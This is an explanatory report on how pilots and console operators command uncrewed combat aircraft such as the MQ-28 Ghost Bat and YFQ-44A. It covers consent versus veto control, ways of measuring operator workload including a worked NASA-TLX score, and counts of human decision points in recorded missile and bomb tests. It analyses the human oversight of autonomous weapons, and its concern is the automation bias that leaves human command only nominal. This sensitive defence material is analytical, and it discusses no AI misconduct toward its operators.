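# Human-machine teaming and operator workload in uncrewed combat aircraft: how it is measured and why it matters for control

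## How a pilot commands uncrewed combat aircraft, and what workload means

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters and carry out tasks that a human sets. CCA is also the name of the US Air Force programme that buys them. The programme has two designs in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and the service wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. F-22 pilots will be the first to command them from the air. Nobody has settled how many aircraft one person will handle, and proposals range from three to eight CCA per crewed fighter.

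A pilot cannot steer several other jets while flying one, so the pilot gives brief orders and software works out the turns, the radar settings and most of the steps of an attack. The pilot's approval may then be the last human decision before an aircraft launches a missile. The pilot is in command of that shot if they have time to look at the target, know enough to judge it and can refuse, but only nominally in command if they approve because they have no time to do anything else. These cases can look identical to an observer, so measuring pilot workload, long a speciality of cockpit designers, also matters for the control of weapons.

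### Who flies, who tasks and who authorises fire

In a team of one F-22 and three CCA, the F-22 pilot flies the F-22, and nobody flies the CCA in the ordinary sense. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* briefing slides describe them as “battle managed” rather than “flown”. In the slides, maintenance staff launch the aircraft, air traffic controllers or monitored software direct it near the airfield, and command centres follow the whole fleet. During the mission, crews on several kinds of platform can give the tactical orders, so the person in charge of a CCA at a given moment may be in a fighter or at a console on the ground.

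Two layers of software handle the tasks left to the aircraft. Flight autonomy keeps it flying safely, and mission autonomy turns a human's order into manoeuvres, sensor use and attack steps. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* explains that the service buys mission autonomy separately from the airframe. Collins Aerospace and Shield AI supply it, and the aircraft manufacturers integrate both layers, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Mission autonomy can even be changed during a sortie. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026) describes one in which flight autonomy took Anduril's jet to the test airspace, Shield AI's software flew a series of test tasks, and Anduril's own mission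 autonomy then flew the same series. This separation is convenient for buyers but complicates workload measurement, because new software can change how often the aircraft needs correcting even when the airframe is unchanged. A workload result from one software package may therefore not hold for the next.

The decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", according to the Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service.

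### An engagement, step by step

An engagement is one attack on one target, from finding it to assessing the result. American doctrine splits an engagement into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

Finding means noticing that something may be there. Software can do this with the aircraft's own sensors, after a human decides where to send the aircraft and what it should search for. Fixing means establishing where the thing is and what it is. A person can dispute the identification at this step. For CCA, Air Force officers told Aerospace America that autonomy may help identify threats but that operators still validate hostile status. Tracking means keeping the position current. It is the most mechanical step, though a person may break it off. Targeting means choosing what to attack, with which weapon and from which aircraft, and checking the choice against the rules of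 engagement. Engaging means firing. Assessing means judging whether the shot worked and whether to fire again, which is a new decision about the same target.

In a July 2026 test, a YFQ-44A, the prototype of Anduril's jet, fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026), software searched for the target, locked on and computed an intercept course, a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then carried out the release. By that account, a person took part in only one of the six steps. But the Air Force general who oversees the programme told DVIDS that the aircraft ran the firing sequence "within pilot-defined parameters", so somebody had also decided beforehand what the aircraft was allowed to do.

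This gives two ways to count human involvement. A command count is the number of orders that people send to the uncrewed aircraft during an engagement. For the July shot, as reported, it is one. A human decision point is a moment when a person could choose otherwise and the choice would change what happens. The July shot had at least two, because setting the parameters was also one. The command count is lower than the number of decision points whenever other people also make decisions, so the four commands that preceded a missile shot by an Australian MQ-28 in December 2025 may not include every human decision. Neither count measures how good the decisions were. Pressing a button without looking still counts as a decision point, since the pilot could have chosen not to press it.

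Crewed formations provide more evidence of whether the leader is following events, because their members talk to each other. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2022 study of monitoring aircrew, used such exchanges to divide a mission into shared tasks, each accompanied by at least two transmitted sentences. The tasks included searching for a target, approaching it and checking its status after a shot. When software does these tasks, the exchanges no longer take place, and much of that evidence is lost.

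### Consent, veto and the level of an order

Under consent, the machine acts only after a person approves, whereas under veto it proceeds unless a person stops it in time. CCA work by consent. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes flight leads who keep control so that they can verify and consent to any use of weapons, and test teams at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida apply the rule even to simulated shots. Ground-based air defence is a familiar example of veto. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, explains that in automatic mode such a system fires at an incoming threat by itself while operators supervise and can abort.

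One aircraft can use different modes of control for different stages of a task. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) divides every task into four stages (observe, orient, decide, act) and gives each stage its own set of permitted modes. For the last stage of a landing, these might be manual control, full automation, or automation with a veto. Similarly, a CCA could search with no human involvement, choose an approach route subject to the pilot's veto, and fire only with the pilot's consent. “A human in the loop” is therefore a vague description of such an aircraft unless the stage is specified.

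Consent and veto differ in what happens when the pilot does not respond. If the link drops or the pilot is busy evading a missile, the aircraft holds fire under consent but shoots under veto. Time pressure can also prevent a response. Suppose the pilot has ten seconds to veto a shot and needs seven to check the target. One proposal is manageable, but if two aircraft propose shots at once, the pilot finishes the second check at fourteen seconds, four seconds after the window closes. Under consent, the same overload delays the shot instead. That is safer for the people being targeted, but a queue of requests in the middle of a fight also gives the pilot a strong reason to start approving them without checking.

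Lost links are common enough in war that crews plan for them. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, describes the "contracts" that human formations brief before take-off, which set out what each aircraft will do if the radio fails. Penney wants the same for collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). If the link to a CCA fails, the human commands it almost entirely through the instructions briefed before take-off.

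Orders also differ in how much they leave to the software. “Turn left” specifies the manoeuvre, and the pilot must know where the uncrewed aircraft is, what lies to its left and when the turn should stop. “Fly formation” specifies the aircraft's position relative to another and leaves the steering to software. “Attack target” specifies only the result, and the mission autonomy handles the route, sensors and timing until it requests permission to fire. Real interfaces combine these levels. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an F-22 pilot directing an MQ-20 drone could move its waypoints, send it on combat patrol or give it “threat engagement tasks”.

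Penney, a former F-16 pilot, calls the detailed end of this range directive control and the open end descriptive control. Telling a human wingman “Break right, flare” is directive, while sending a trusted wingman off alone to look at a possible threat is descriptive. Directive control is hard work because the leader has to imagine the view from the other cockpit and more or less fly that aircraft too. Descriptive control reduces that work but allows surprises. In one set of industry simulations, a swarm bunched together on its way to the target, sacrificing its outer aircraft to protect those inside. Penney also points out that the software is most likely to need detailed direction in confusing situations, when the human has the least attention to give.

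In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte divide a task into four parts: an action, a target, success criteria, and constraints such as a time limit or a camera angle. The pilot must always specify the action and the target. The success criteria often follow from the action, and the constraints are optional. The system picks a value for any constraint the pilot leaves out, so a shorter order leaves more decisions to the system.

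A single good order can restore some of the commander's opportunities to make decisions later in the mission, under conditions the commander sets in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a scenario in which a commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to safety. The commander chooses one of the proposed courses of action and ranks concealment above speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and must send the commander a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time.

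### Workload and the ways to measure it

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their current tasks take up. Aircraft designers have long worried about it. In Penney's account, the engineers of the F-4 fighter feared that one pilot could not manoeuvre, run the radar and fire missiles all at once, so they added a second cockpit. Supervisory load is the part of workload that comes from monitoring, tasking and correcting automated aircraft. Ernst et al. expect it to grow until managing escorting drones is a main function of the fighter pilot and flying is a lesser one.

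An interface can lower a pilot's workload without giving the pilot less information. The first plan for the Sidewinder missile included a gauge to show the pilot that the missile had locked on. Glenn Tierney, a test pilot, objected to looking away from the target to read it, so the engineers replaced the gauge with an audible tone, which fighter pilots still use. The tone gave the pilot the same information with less effort. An interface can also reduce workload by leaving information out, and a workload measurement alone does not distinguish between these two kinds of reduction.

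Researchers measure workload in five main ways. The simplest is to have the pilot rate afterwards how demanding a flight or simulator run was, usually on a standard questionnaire. Ratings are easy to collect, and they capture strain that has no outward signs. But they depend on memory, and they combine ten dull minutes and twenty frantic seconds into a single judgement.

Another approach measures a person's spare capacity. The experimenter adds a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and treats slower or missed responses as a sign that the main task has used up that capacity. In a team with CCA, flying the pilot's own jet can serve as the second task. If the pilot holds altitude less steadily whenever the CCA need attention, supervising them is interfering with flying. However, the second task adds to the workload, and a sensible pilot may drop it on purpose.

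Physiological signals can also indicate workload. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) lists measures that include the duration of eye fixations, fluctuations in the heartbeat, and stress hormones in blood, saliva or urine. Eye and heart sensors can record throughout a flight without anyone having to question the pilot. But a fighter pilot's heart also speeds up under acceleration and fear, and an eye tracker records only where the eyes pointed, which doesn't establish what the pilot understood.

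Task models don't require a pilot. An analyst lists the steps of a mission, gives each a duration or a degree of demand, and adds up the load on the operator at each moment. One common output is utilisation, the fraction of time an operator is busy with tasks. If an engagement lasts 120 seconds and the pilot's steps take 45 of them, utilisation is 37.5%. The main advantage of this calculation is that designers can do it before an aircraft exists. However, it assumes that the pilot performs every step on the list, including checks that a pilot under pressure might skip.

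Behaviour logs record the pilot's orders, corrections and refusals, and the time each one took. Damacharla and colleagues list the frequency of interventions among these measures, along with the fraction of task time that a user must spend on one robot. Researchers use that fraction to calculate fan-out, an estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise. Although logs are hard to dispute, they are easy to misread, because a pilot who never intervenes may have excellent software or may have stopped watching.

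### A NASA-TLX score worked through

The standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), has six scales: mental demand (thinking, deciding and searching), physical demand (bodily effort), temporal demand (time pressure), performance (how well the person thinks the task went), effort (how hard the person had to work for that result) and frustration (how irritated or discouraged the person felt). *Towards Intuitive HMI for UAV Control* (Zorić, Vasiljević and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which each rating runs from 0 to 20. The performance scale runs from good to bad, so a pilot who is pleased with the result gives a low number.

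The full procedure adds weights. The person looks at every possible pair of scales, fifteen pairs in all, and says which of the two contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, between 0 and 5, and the six weights add up to 15. Here is an invented pilot after a simulated mission with three CCA:

| Scale | Rating (0–20) | Weight | Rating × weight |
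|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Physical demand | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Performance | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Effort | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Frustration | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 15 | 192 |

The unweighted score, called raw TLX, is the plain average: 60 / 6 = 10. The weighted score is 192 / 15 = 12.8. Many studies multiply by five to get a figure out of 100, which here gives 50 raw and 64 weighted. The pilot sat still throughout and so gave a low physical rating, which pulls down the raw average but has no weight in the weighted score. Supervising aircraft is nearly all mental work, so raw scores for it will tend to look low. A raw score from one study is therefore not comparable with a weighted score from another.

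Zorić and colleagues chose the raw version because people may re-anchor their ratings when the nature of the task changes, and the weights may then no longer be valid. The same concern applies to CCA trials. The Zorić experiment also shows that a higher workload rating doesn't always come with worse performance. Twelve people steered a simulated drone through a maze, once with a joystick and once by moving their arms in front of a camera. All twelve rated the arm control as the heavier load, but two of them were faster with it.

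### Too much work and too little

Performance usually suffers when workload is very high or very low. When it is very high, tasks queue up and people drop the ones that seem least important at the time, which can easily include taking a second look at a target that the software has already identified. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that “we risk drowning people in the data” and said that pilots would need a relatively simple set of decisions, Trevithick reports.

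When workload is low, people who only watch tend to lose attention. They stop updating their picture of the fight and must rebuild it before they can act. Dudek and Schulte suggest giving the pilot some of the choices during a long automated task, because contributing may keep a person more vigilant than passive monitoring does. They base this design idea on older research on monitoring and did not test it themselves. A CCA test pilot's account in War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises* illustrates what staying alert involves. On the first live flight of the mission software in one of these aircraft, the pilot was watching a single jet, with an expert on call. The jet only had to hold height and speed inside a box on the map, but it made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot stepped in with a heading that the team had planned beforehand.

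A low workload score is therefore ambiguous. The pilot may have delegated well and have attention to spare for the one decision that matters, or may have lost track of what is happening. A pilot who is unaware of having missed an error will probably rate performance as good, which lowers the NASA-TLX score. If the pilot in the table had overlooked a misidentified target and rated performance at 2 instead of 6, the raw score would have fallen from 10 to 9.3.

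The specific danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. The usual measure is the catch rate, the share of a machine's wrong proposals that the human rejects. A pilot who rejects seven out of ten wrong proposals has a catch rate of 70%. Testers also need to measure the share of sound proposals the pilot accepts, because a pilot who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but also rejects every sound proposal. The test pilot in War on the Rocks expects that operators without better guidance will reject whatever they do not understand, including manoeuvres that are unexpected but correct.

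*Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a Munich dissertation on commanding drones from a fighter cockpit, reports four simulator studies with German Air Force pilots. One study compared having the system propose a solution with having it criticise an order the pilot had already given. Dudek found that criticism can improve the detection of system errors, but the pilots needed more time for each interaction, so an air force that chose its interface by speed alone would choose the one that proposes solutions.

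In this report, a person has substantive command when they have the time to examine what the machine proposes, the information to judge it and the power to block it. They must also have a record of catching wrong proposals under realistic workload.

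## The MQ-28 missile shot of December 2025 and its four commands

On 8 December 2025, an uncrewed MQ-28A Ghost Bat shot down a jet-powered target drone with an AMRAAM missile over the Woomera range in South Australia. Boeing's Australian division designed the MQ-28 as a CCA for the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF). American CCA have since fired the same type of missile, according to the US Air Force and Defense Daily, but the Woomera shot is especially useful here because Boeing listed the orders that the human operator gave. The list has four orders, also described as four "major" ones. FlightGlobal soon ran the headline *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*. Whether the input was minimal depends on what one counts, and the total for this engagement can be anything from one to nine.

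### The three aircraft at Woomera

According to Boeing (2025), the MQ-28, an F/A-18F Super Hornet and an E-7A Wedgetail took off from separate places. The Super Hornet is a two-seat fighter, and the Wedgetail is a converted airliner with a large radar and a crew of controllers at consoles. Once the MQ-28 was airborne, an operator in the E-7A took "custodianship" of it, which covered its safety and oversight of the engagement. The Super Hornet joined the MQ-28 in formation to provide sensor coverage. After the Super Hornet had identified and tracked the target, all three aircraft shared the targeting data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A, and destroyed the target with an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that can hit aircraft beyond visual range.

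Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the RAAF, gave a matching account in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, Sydney* (2025). He said the target was handed off to the E-7A, whose operator then gave the MQ-28 the "command authorities" to deploy, engage and fire.

The person who authorised the shot was aboard the E-7A, which flew between 100 and 200 miles behind the MQ-28, according to Boeing's MQ-28 programme director, Glen Ferguson, in Breaking Defense's *Aussies buy seven more MQ-28 Ghost Bat CCAs following live-fire demo* (2025). Controllers in radar aircraft routinely direct crewed fighters from such distances. From that distance, the operator had to judge the target from data on a screen, and much of the judgement rested on an identification made in another aircraft.

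It is unclear how much the MQ-28 could have done without the Super Hornet. Neither Boeing nor the Australian military would say whether it could identify and track the target by itself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. Ferguson later said in a briefing that the MQ-28 used its own sensor to provide the AIM-120's mid-course guidance, the updates on the target's position that the missile needs until its own small radar can take over. So the aircraft could apparently track the target after launch, but Boeing has not said whether it could find and identify the target by itself.

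### Four orders and the choices between them

Colin Miller, who heads Phantom Works, Boeing's advanced development division, listed the commands at the same briefing. The operator told the MQ-28 to take off, then to fly a combat air patrol, which means holding in an assigned area and waiting for targets. The operator then committed the aircraft to an intercept, sending it off the patrol to pursue the target, and finally cleared it to arm and fire.

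All four commands are open-ended orders, which Penney calls descriptive, and none specifies a heading, height or speed. If nobody sent those separately, software chose them, along with the spacing from the Super Hornet, the path to a firing position and probably the exact moment of release. Boeing's account mentions only one of these choices, the change of position before the shot.

Miller referred to "major" commands, so there may also have been minor ones. Boeing has not said what would count as a minor command, but examples might include correcting the patrol area, accepting custody of the aircraft, or acknowledging a warning.

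It is also doubtful that one person gave all four orders, although Miller spoke of a single operator. The E-7A operator took over only once the MQ-28 was airborne, so somebody else may have ordered the take-off, which would fit Boeing's usual procedure. Ferguson's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Take Part in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026), in The Aviationist, describes a "launch and recovery operator" who oversees the departure and then hands the aircraft to a crew in the air. The same operator takes it back for the landing, according to Ferguson's *The MQ-28 Ghost Bat Is Now Flying in the U.S* (2026), also in The Aviationist. Miller's list ends with the shot and does not include the landing.

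### Counting again by decision

Counting commands misses human decisions that never reach the MQ-28 as orders, so the table breaks down the Woomera engagement by human decision point. Answers that include "probably" are inferences from how such tests work.

| Question | Published answer | Human decision point? |
|---|---|---|
| Who identified the target? | The Super Hornet; how far its crew relied on software is not public | Probably |
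| Who declared it hostile? | Not public | Probably, before take-off |
| Who picked the MQ-28 to shoot? | Not public | Probably, before take-off |
| Who ordered the intercept? | "The operator", presumably in the E-7A | Yes |
| Who authorised fire? | The E-7A operator | Yes |
| Who could abort? | Not public; the E-7A operator had oversight of the engagement | Probably |
| Who watched range safety? | Not public; the E-7A operator was responsible for the MQ-28's safety | Probably |

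Two of these decisions, declaring the target hostile and choosing which aircraft should shoot, were hardly open on the day. The target at Woomera was a Phoenix Jet, an Australian-made drone built as a target, as the Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirmed, and the flight's purpose was to have the MQ-28 shoot. The people who wrote the test plan had presumably settled both questions weeks earlier. In combat, declaring an aircraft hostile is among the gravest judgements, and choosing the shooter is a real tactical problem.

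The power to abort is hard to count for a different reason, which is that it lasts over a period of time. If an operator can call off an attack at any time between the intercept order and the launch, an analyst has to choose whether to count one decision point or a continuous series of them. The MQ-28 was still guiding the missile after launch, so a person might in principle have told it to stop, but Boeing has not said whether the operator had such a command. Range safety raises the same difficulty, because ranges that host live missiles normally have their own staff with authority to halt a test, and those staff may have had as much power over this shot as anyone in the air.

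It is also unclear where one decision ends and the next begins. Miller treated "arm and fire" as one command, while Chappell named three authorities (deploy, engage, fire) for what seems to be the same stretch of the mission. The handoff of the target could be a decision by the Super Hornet's crew, who might have held the information back until they were sure, but not if the data link shared it automatically.

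The totals spread out accordingly:

| Counting rule | Events | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions to fire | Arm and fire | 1 |
| Orders to the MQ-28 once there was a target | Intercept; arm and fire | 2 |
| Decisions in the engagement that Boeing places with an operator or a crewed aircraft | Identification; intercept; arm and fire | 3 |
| "Major commands" in the flight | Take-off; patrol; intercept; arm and fire | 4 |
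| Every decision in the first table | Seven questions, one decision each | 7 |
| The same, with take-off and patrol | As above, plus two orders | 9 |

Boeing's count of four commands covers the flight up to the shot. The engagement itself began with the search for a target, so it took two commands, or three if the patrol was part of the search. Each total is correct, but a reader who compares Boeing's four with another company's two without checking where each count started could easily conclude that the second aircraft needs half the supervision, even if the two aircraft are identical.

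A larger problem is that all the totals count all decisions equally. The E-7A operator could have refused to fire, and surely would have if a stray aircraft had entered the range, but had no reason to reject the target as the wrong one. Neither Boeing nor the Department mentions a decoy, a friendly aircraft or a false identification for the operator to catch. If the MQ-28 made no wrong proposals, the operator's catch rate is undefined (zero over zero), and the record would be the same for a perfect operator as for one who would have approved anything.

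### Are fewer commands better?

Boeing presents short orders as a strength. Its *Advancing into the future* (2025) describes flight tests and simulations in which a Super Hornet controlled other aircraft with "simple commands". This approach is understandable, because software handles headings and heights well, and a person who doesn't have to steer a second jet has more attention for deciding whether the object on the screen should be shot down.

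Another advantage of Miller's list, unrelated to effort, is that its four orders come at points where the stakes rise: taking off, going on station, turning towards a particular target, and firing. If the aircraft does wait for each order, as the accounts suggest, an operator who is unsure can withhold the next one, and a Ghost Bat left on patrol without further orders has attacked nobody. Forty steering corrections would give the operator more to do without adding any stopping point as useful as these.

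Every short order leaves the software to make choices that the operator may never see, and some of those choices affect the operator's next decision. The route to a target, for example, affects how long the operator has to authorise a shot. Suppose the MQ-28 and its target each fly at 250 metres per second, and a missile shot is likely to work within a band 15 kilometres deep. If the software flies the aircraft straight at the oncoming target, the gap closes at 500 metres per second and the aircraft crosses the band in 30 seconds. If it picks a route on which the gap closes at 250 metres per second, the operator has a minute. (The depth of the band would also change with the angle, which this calculation ignores.) The order to intercept is the same in both cases, and the software may well have picked the route for another reason, such as staying out of the target's radar.

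This doesn't defeat the case for short orders, since nobody seriously proposes that an operator 150 miles away should fly the intercept by hand. But it does suggest that designers should give the operator some view of what an order has set in motion, such as a display of the planned route and the seconds left before the shot expires. It also exposes a gap in the argument that short orders free the operator's attention for the target. That argument depends on operators giving the target the attention they save. Perhaps they do, but it might also go to other aircraft, the radio, or nothing much, and no published account describes what the E-7A operator was doing between the third and fourth commands.

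If the list of four orders is complete, it rules out that somebody was flying the MQ-28 remotely with a joystick and calling it autonomy. Counts can also compare two versions of the software on the same mission. If last year's version needed twelve orders and this year's needs four, the operators are correcting it less, though possibly because they have stopped trying. A log that shows an order to fire before every weapon release is decent evidence that the aircraft needs an operator's consent to fire, and the total number of orders hardly matters for this purpose.

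### One operator and several Ghost Bats

The most obvious omission from the command count is time. Boeing has released neither the length of the flight nor a record of how the operator spent it, so the figures here are invented. If the four commands took five seconds each in a 40-minute flight, the operator spent 20 of 2,400 seconds giving orders, a utilisation of 0.8%. If the operator also spent 30 minutes watching the MQ-28's position, fuel and sensor picture, utilisation would rise to about 76% with the same four commands.

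The accounts that Boeing and the Australian Department of Defence have published also contain no other workload measurements, such as a NASA-TLX score, response times, eye-tracking data or an error count. The team may have collected such data without publishing it. But the purpose of the trial was to show that the MQ-28 could use a weapon, and Wing Commander Phillip Parsons of the RAAF said that the team went from idea to execution in nine months, which would not have left much time to study the operator.

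The same information is missing for an earlier demonstration that bears more directly on workload. In June 2025, Boeing (2025) announced that a single operator aboard an E-7A had taken control of two MQ-28s in flight and a third, "digital" one in a mission against an airborne target. A digital aircraft exists only in software but still takes some of the operator's attention. Kadidal's report in Janes, *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target*, put "control" in quotation marks, which seems fair for a job that consists of tasking. Ferguson said the trial had validated a key element of how the MQ-28 is meant to operate.

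The test showed that the radios and software let one console direct several aircraft at once, but it leaves nearly everything about the operator open. The announcement doesn't state how many orders the mission took, whether two aircraft ever needed attention in the same few seconds, or whether the operator neglected one while dealing with another. Four commands for each of three aircraft would make twelve, which would be no burden over an hour but would be one in a minute. An intercept tends to require decisions about several aircraft at the same time, so the average workload is a poor guide to the busiest minute.

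A further reason for caution in applying these tests to a fighter cockpit is that the E-7A operator, whose job is to control aircraft, sits at a console while somebody else flies. A pilot controlling the same Ghost Bats must also fly a jet and possibly avoid a missile. Pat Conroy, the Australian minister for defence industry, told the Sydney press conference that the government wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. That ratio determines how many the RAAF would buy, but not who would supervise them or how many one person can manage.

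Portfolio's *Megtörtént a nagy áttörés az amerikai teszten* (2026), a Hungarian report on a later MQ-28 test, remarks that an aircraft needing constant, dedicated supervision from the ground merely moves the workload from the cockpit to the control station. The same applies to supervision from a console in an E-7A. A Super Hornet pilot might truthfully report that the Ghost Bat in formation added almost no workload, because a colleague 150 miles back was supervising it.

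### An exercise in the Pacific and a bomb in California

The MQ-28's next large outing, the multinational exercise Valiant Shield, brought it closer to the crews who might one day command it. It operated from the island of Rota, in the Northern Marianas, from 21 June to 1 July 2026. According to Tran, in *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*, the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit led the work with collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) and exists partly to pass operators' feedback to the companies that make the aircraft and their mission autonomy. The MQ-28 flew with F-35s, an F-15EX and several radar and surveillance aircraft, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Boeing’s MQ-28 Integrates With US Air Force, Coalition Aircraft in Valiant Shield*.

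Those crews flew with the MQ-28, but it is unclear whether any of them gave it a direct order, according to TWZ's *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots*. The nearest thing to a published comment on workload came from a weapon systems officer, the second crew member in the F-15EX. The officer said in TWZ's *F-15EX And Ghost Bat Team Up Over Pacific During Valiant Shield* that the jet's large, customisable display made it much easier to pull data together than the F-15E's four old screens. That is encouraging for controlling drones from the back seat, but it is one officer's opinion of the displays in two fighters, and the officer did not mention how well a crew could supervise a Ghost Bat from either.

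On 1 December 2026 Boeing announced that an MQ-28 had dropped a bomb for the first time, at the US Navy's Point Mugu range in California. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* that the aircraft flew itself to a release position while limiting its exposure to simulated threats, and that a Boeing operator at a ground control station then authorised the attack. New Atlas' *Boeing’s Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California* reports that the aircraft could not have released the bomb without that authorisation. Boeing withheld the date of the test and did not say whether the bomb hit, according to UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*.

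The public record of the bomb test contains one human order, against four at Woomera. This difference does not show that human control fell, because Boeing did not publish a list of commands this time and the one order is only the one it chose to mention. The GBU-39/B is also a small glide bomb designed for fixed targets, as Portfolio notes, and a person can choose a fixed target days in advance. Boeing has not said who chose the target in this test. That choice may have been the most carefully considered decision of the engagement, or it may have been a formality if the target was a marked spot on a range.

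## US Air Force flights with collaborative combat aircraft, 2025 to 2026

The US Air Force wants the pilot of a single-seat F-22 to do the job that an operator at a console did over Woomera. Its flights in 2025 and 2026 tested the parts of that job separately. Two CCA prototypes fired missiles, apparently without a fighter pilot in command. In other flights, several fighter pilots commanded drones in the air, but the only shots on record were simulated.

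### Missiles fired at digital targets

New Atlas reported that the person who ordered the YFQ-44A to fire a missile in July 2026 was on the ground. The Air Force mentioned a human operator in its release but did not give a location. Anduril called the shot a "beyond-line-of-sight" strike, which could refer to the distance to the target or the radio link to the operator. The operator had one aircraft to watch and one order on record, so the supervisory load was close to the minimum for the job.

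The target was digital, so the missile had nothing physical to hit. An Air Force spokesperson told Military Times reporter Stassis that the missile was inert, though New Atlas describes it as live. The difference hardly matters for judging the operator, who had no real aircraft to identify either way.

Before the shot, the YFQ-44A carried inert missiles without releasing them. The testers then checked in a simulated environment that the data link worked and that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. Those checks don't show whether operators simply accept what the aircraft proposes. Testing that requires giving operators a bad proposal and observing how they respond.

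Digital targets would make it easy to test whether an operator catches the software's mistakes. Testers can't send up a real airliner to see whether an operator would shoot at it, but they can add a simulated one to the data. Twenty simulated contacts, including five friendly aircraft that the software labels hostile, would be enough to estimate roughly how often the operator catches the error. Neither the Air Force nor Anduril has mentioned using mislabeled contacts in the July test.

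General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November 2026 at the China Lake range in California, and Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) reports that its target was also digital. It was the first CCA to fire from an internal weapons bay. The company's announcement, *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), is mainly about the bay and does not mention who ordered the shot, where that person sat or what the software did beforehand. The preparatory flights included the same checks on operator commands, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Air Force policy implies that a person authorised the release, and the July test suggests that this person was on the ground, but both are inferences.

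### What "pilot-defined parameters" can contain

The Air Force said in its July release that only a human decides to release a weapon, and that the aircraft executes the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These two statements seem to conflict.

UK Defence Journal reconciles them as a division of labour, in which a human sets the parameters and authorises the weapon's use, and the aircraft then carries out parts of the sequence. Air Data News gives the same order of events. Crewed aircraft have long worked in a similar way. In many jets, the pilot decides to bomb and consents to the release by holding down a button, and a computer drops the bomb at the moment it has calculated.

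The comparison works if the pilot has a particular target in mind when pressing the button. But the two statements could also both be true of a much looser arrangement. Compare two invented authorisations:

- One missile, at the contact now on the screen, within the next 20 seconds, provided that its identification does not change.
- Up to four missiles, at any contact that the software classes as hostile, inside a box 60 kilometres by 40, for the next ten minutes.

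In each case, a human gives a single command and the aircraft then works within limits the pilot set. In the second case, however, the software picks the targets, classifies them as hostile and chooses how many missiles to fire, and the pilot may never see what the aircraft is shooting at. The Air Force's statement that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" suggests something like the first. The service has not published the parameters from either missile test, so outsiders can't verify this.

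How long an authorisation lasts matters even when the target does not change. If the aircraft and its target close at 500 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 10 kilometres in 20 seconds, and the situation is still roughly the one the pilot judged. In two minutes the gap shrinks by 60 kilometres, and a friendly aircraft may have entered the area. The pilot could in principle withdraw consent, since according to the release the operator keeps command "at all times", but only if the link works and the pilot is still watching.

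"Pilot-defined" is also vague about how much the pilot decides. The pilot might choose each limit in flight, approve a set of them in the briefing or accept the defaults. A busy pilot will tend to accept the defaults, which leaves part of the decision to the people who wrote them. A useful record of a CCA shot would therefore include the parameters, who set them and when, and whether the operator had seen the target by then.

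### Orders from the cockpit

In July 2025 Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and tests the service's equipment, announced that pilots in an F-16C and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, experimental uncrewed jets, during a training event at Eglin. This was the earliest of the cockpit flights and the most demanding by number of drones. The F-16C has one seat and the F-15E has two, so the event allowed a comparison between a pilot working alone and one who can share the work. The Air Force has not published any workload figures from it.

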